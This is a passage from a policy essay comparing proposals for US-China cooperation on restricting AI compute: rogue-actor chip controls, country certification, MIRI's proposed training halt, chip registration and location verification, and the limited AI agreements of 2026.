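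India and most of Europe are outside those groups, and the Diffusion Rule's caps on India and 17 EU members never took effect. The caps may have discouraged some investment while companies expected them, but they cannot explain why these countries have so little computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance in its worldwide dataset in early 2025, while Britain, Germany and Japan had only marginal shares. The Diffusion Rule set almost no limits on these three close allies.

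Restricted countries have little chance for now to switch to Chinese chips, although critics of the Diffusion Rule had warned that they would. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved plans to sell AI chips globally because it cannot meet demand at home. Chinese models are much easier to get than Chinese chips. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services abroad give these models a way to spread. The November rule does not seem to stop a Malaysian company from running Kimi on Nvidia chips for its own customers.

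## Proposals for the United States and China to restrict compute together

American chip controls aim to limit what China can buy. Some writers propose instead that the United States and China, as the two leading AI powers, work together to keep dangerous computing power from others, or limit their own developers as well. There is a similar precedent from 1975, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to restrict nuclear exports while remaining enemies in most other respects.

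A supplier group that included China would cover nearly every likely supplier. Without China, Huawei might one day sell to everyone the group refuses. China's membership would also remove the most obvious commercial motive for the controls, since members could hardly use them to keep China behind. But the United States and China have almost all of the leading AI developers, and both would gain if nobody else caught up.

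The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than it looks, because by 1975 the Soviet Union could build everything it was agreeing not to sell, whereas China cannot yet make chips as good as Nvidia's. The United States would therefore be asking China to help restrict a product that American rules still partly prevent it from buying. China would probably want looser chip controls in return, which supporters of those controls most want to prevent.

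### Keeping chips from rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers. They want to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, which might use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid.

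A company selling advanced chips would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would verify the disposal of old chips to prevent secret resale. The plan also suggests an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

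Under this plan, fear of sabotage would restrain the superpowers, and they would not have to limit their own computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues call the expected deterrent mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to building an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals could corrupt the training data, hack the cooling system or, at worst, bomb the data centre.

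Law-abiding buyers in other countries could still get chips under licence. But under the plan, their governments would have no vote on who counts as a rogue and no guaranteed share of the technology.

China's reason to take part would be self-preservation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, because stolen material would have endangered everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might guard its chips for the same reason. But their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and reroutes them to China, and they also want to ensure that "the broader Western world remains at the forefront". A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the controls would be aimed at China.

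### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. Each government would regulate its own companies. The proposal's models include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries fight money laundering.

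Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to sell it chips. In one version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law before it could get a certificate. In most embargoes, each member gains by continuing to trade with the target while the others refuse. Here, a member that did so could lose its own certificate, and with it far more trade than it had kept.

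This threat would work well against a small country but badly against the United States or China. If either broke the standards, the other members would have to stop buying many of its goods, because companies now use AI to design and make so many products, and few governments could afford to lose that trade. The standards also exclude AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, because Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder. A government could therefore escape the standards by putting its most dangerous project under military command.

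Of the three designs, certification offers outsiders the most. Any country could qualify by meeting the standards. Countries without leading AI developers would have seats on the board, and poorer ones could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The organisation or a separate body would also share safe AI technology.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players might start the scheme and use the trade bans to bring in the rest. The founders would then write the first standards, and might choose ones that their own companies could meet cheaply but newcomers could not.

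### A halt that binds the leaders

The most far-reaching proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, as a threat to human survival. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would stop racing to build superintelligence, possibly for decades, and get every other country to stop too.

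The draft forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Leading developers already go well over the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the limit, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used 66 times the limit. About a thousand H100 chips could reach the limit in a month, so China's shortage of chips would hardly matter for training, and the United States would lose much of the benefit of having more chips.

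Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre. Running 16-bit calculations at 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 chips would pass the lower limit in 18 days but take five years to reach the upper one. A hundred such groups could reach the upper limit in 18 days if their owner found a way to link them efficiently over long distances, so inspectors would have to look for small hidden groups of chips as well as large data centres.

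Better training methods could make even small runs dangerous. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to reveal violations. This goes well beyond a supplier group, which restricts its members' exports but not their own scientists' research.

Countries that joined could keep using existing AI, and might receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Those that refused could face sanctions and visa bans, and members might disrupt their projects. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Only the United States and China would sit on it at first, but it could admit others.

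Scher and colleagues insist on global participation because narrower halts would not last. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that someone else would probably catch up a couple of years into a joint US-Chinese pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a similar concern when he announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

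### Chips and enriched uranium

Chips resemble enriched uranium most closely in how they are made. Both are physical goods that need large, specialised plants, which few countries have. Hendrycks and colleagues add that more compute makes a more capable model, much as more fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb) can make a bigger explosion. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

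Despite that correlation, the same amount of compute can produce different levels of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched GPT-5 with far less compute. The amount of material needed for a bomb is much more predictable. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one, so an inspector who finds that much missing knows that someone could make a bomb with it.

No number of chips has a comparable meaning. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a particularly dangerous model, and they chose low limits out of caution. Governments that disagree about the danger would have little reason to accept the same limits.

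Any limit they agreed on would also go out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a run just under the limit five years from now would achieve as much as one 32 times larger today. Unlike the supercomputer limits of the 1990s, which had to keep rising, a limit meant to prevent a particular ability would have to keep falling, even as ordinary buyers wanted ever more powerful chips.

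Refusing to sell weapons-grade uranium does ordinary buyers almost no harm because they have little use for it, but the same chip that helps to train a dangerous model can also run a translation service or a hospital's records. A developer in Shanghai can use chips in Malaysia remotely, whereas a bomb-maker must physically have the uranium. Once trained, a model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so taking away its developers' chips does not remove it.

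Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in two respects. Plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, while chips become uncompetitive within a few years, so a country that cannot buy new ones soon falls behind. Designers can also make chips that check their own location and stop working if someone moves or tampers with them. The comparison with uranium therefore gives governments good reason to keep track of chips, but it does not help them decide what limit to set.

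### Registering, locating and inspecting chips

Nuclear inspectors spend much of their time counting and measuring material to check that none is missing. The AI equivalent would start with the registry that Trager and colleagues suggest, which would give every specialised AI chip a unique number and record its owner. Very few factories make the best chips, so officials could record new ones before they left.

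Chips already in use would be harder to find, especially those smuggled into China. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police search for unregistered chips using sales records, electricity use, tips from insiders and surprise inspections.

Timing signals could also show roughly where registered chips are. A computer at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a chip can seem nearer only if someone has copied its secret key to another device.

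Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, though it could not distinguish Singapore from Johor, just across the strait. They think chipmakers could add the feature to some existing chips by updating their built-in software. They also suggest that chips should need regular electronic permission to keep working, so that a stolen chip would eventually shut down.

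If China were a partner, the two countries would have to decide who gave this permission. Chinese ministries would be reluctant to depend on chips that an American company could switch off, and Americans would have similar doubts about a key held by China. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches only in passing.

A chip's location also doesn't show what it is being used for. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips are still at their registered location. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know whether a data centre was training a new model or running an existing one. Under the MIRI draft, they would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Later, they would rely more on tamper-proof features in the chips, which the members would still have to develop.

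Companies and governments would worry about what inspectors might learn. Trager and colleagues would leave inspections inside companies mainly to each country's own regulators, which protects trade secrets. Washington and Beijing would probably not trust each other's regulators enough for that. Hendrycks and colleagues propose having an AI system examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the code breaks the rules, though they call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust that system.

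Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, whereas Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because the most advanced AI needs thousands of expensive chips. Both groups rely on many of the same tools, but a halt requires those tools to be more reliable. Catching nine smugglers out of ten would greatly limit what terrorists could buy, but a halt could fail if inspectors missed a single large project, and each government would fear that the other was running one.

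### What the two governments agreed in 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The two governments do not appear to have published a joint statement on keeping models from third parties.

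In September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November.

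*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese government used "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions computing power or third countries. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

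In early November Bessent said that the dialogue would let the countries exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

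Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result, which Bessent described afterwards in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was an understanding that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

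The announcements contain no limit on training or computing power. The two governments did not agree to register chips, inspect each other's data centres or withhold chips from anyone else. The United States had just tightened its controls on China and did not loosen them.

Deeper cooperation looks unlikely soon. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who helped write the certification proposal, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that they valued AI so much for global competition that aggressive joint action was very difficult.

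Still, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a modest channel can come before a larger agreement. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether two leaders would entrench themselves

If the two countries restricted compute together, others could reasonably suspect them of protecting their lead. Under the MIRI draft, the founders would start with sole control of the council and could punish countries that stayed out. The training limits would apply only to new models, so American and Chinese companies could keep selling existing models trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations, while a developer in India or France could not lawfully train a new one to match them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let a few countries keep nuclear weapons that others had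 to give up, but it obliged those few to negotiate towards disarmament.

Two members could also sustain such an arrangement more easily than ten could. Inspections would help by letting each see whether the other was cheating, just as monitoring has helped ordinary cartels.

The reply to the charge that this would be a cartel is that a cartel would not stop its own members from developing better products. A joint halt would make OpenAI and Moonshot abandon their most ambitious models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. If superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, people in India and France would benefit from the halt as much as Americans and Chinese.

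This is a strong reply to the charge that the leaders want to race ahead alone, but self-restraint does not rule out a cartel, since an ordinary cartel's output quotas also bind every member. AI companies spend enormous sums on new models partly because a competitor might overtake them. If both governments enforced a halt, the companies would avoid much of that spending and could keep charging for the models they already had.

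How much the leading companies could charge would depend on the alternatives. Strong open-weight models, including Moonshot's, are already in circulation, and the draft would let monitored data centres keep running them. Customers who could choose these models would have less reason to pay a high price for a slightly better one. If the two governments restricted open-weight models too, the leading companies would have much more power over their customers.

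The reply would be more convincing if the draft gave other countries seats on the council from the start, guaranteed them access to the best existing models at a fair price, and specified what evidence of safety would end the halt. Without such a test, the two countries with the most to gain from keeping others out would decide when others could begin to compete. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present race creates more.

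The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to deny chips to rogue actors does not limit what the superpowers may build, so they can't make the same reply. The plan's best defence is that terrorist groups and small pariah states are not commercial rivals to anyone. This defence would weaken if the two powers stretched the definition of a rogue actor, for example by restricting a whole country because some of its companies had resold chips. The United States already requires special licences for Malaysia and Brazil on similar grounds.

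The certification scheme is the easiest to defend against the charge of entrenchment, because a challenger could qualify by regulating its developers well and then compete on equal terms. The founders could still use difficult standards to keep newcomers out, and that risk would depend largely on whether the board's other members could change those standards.
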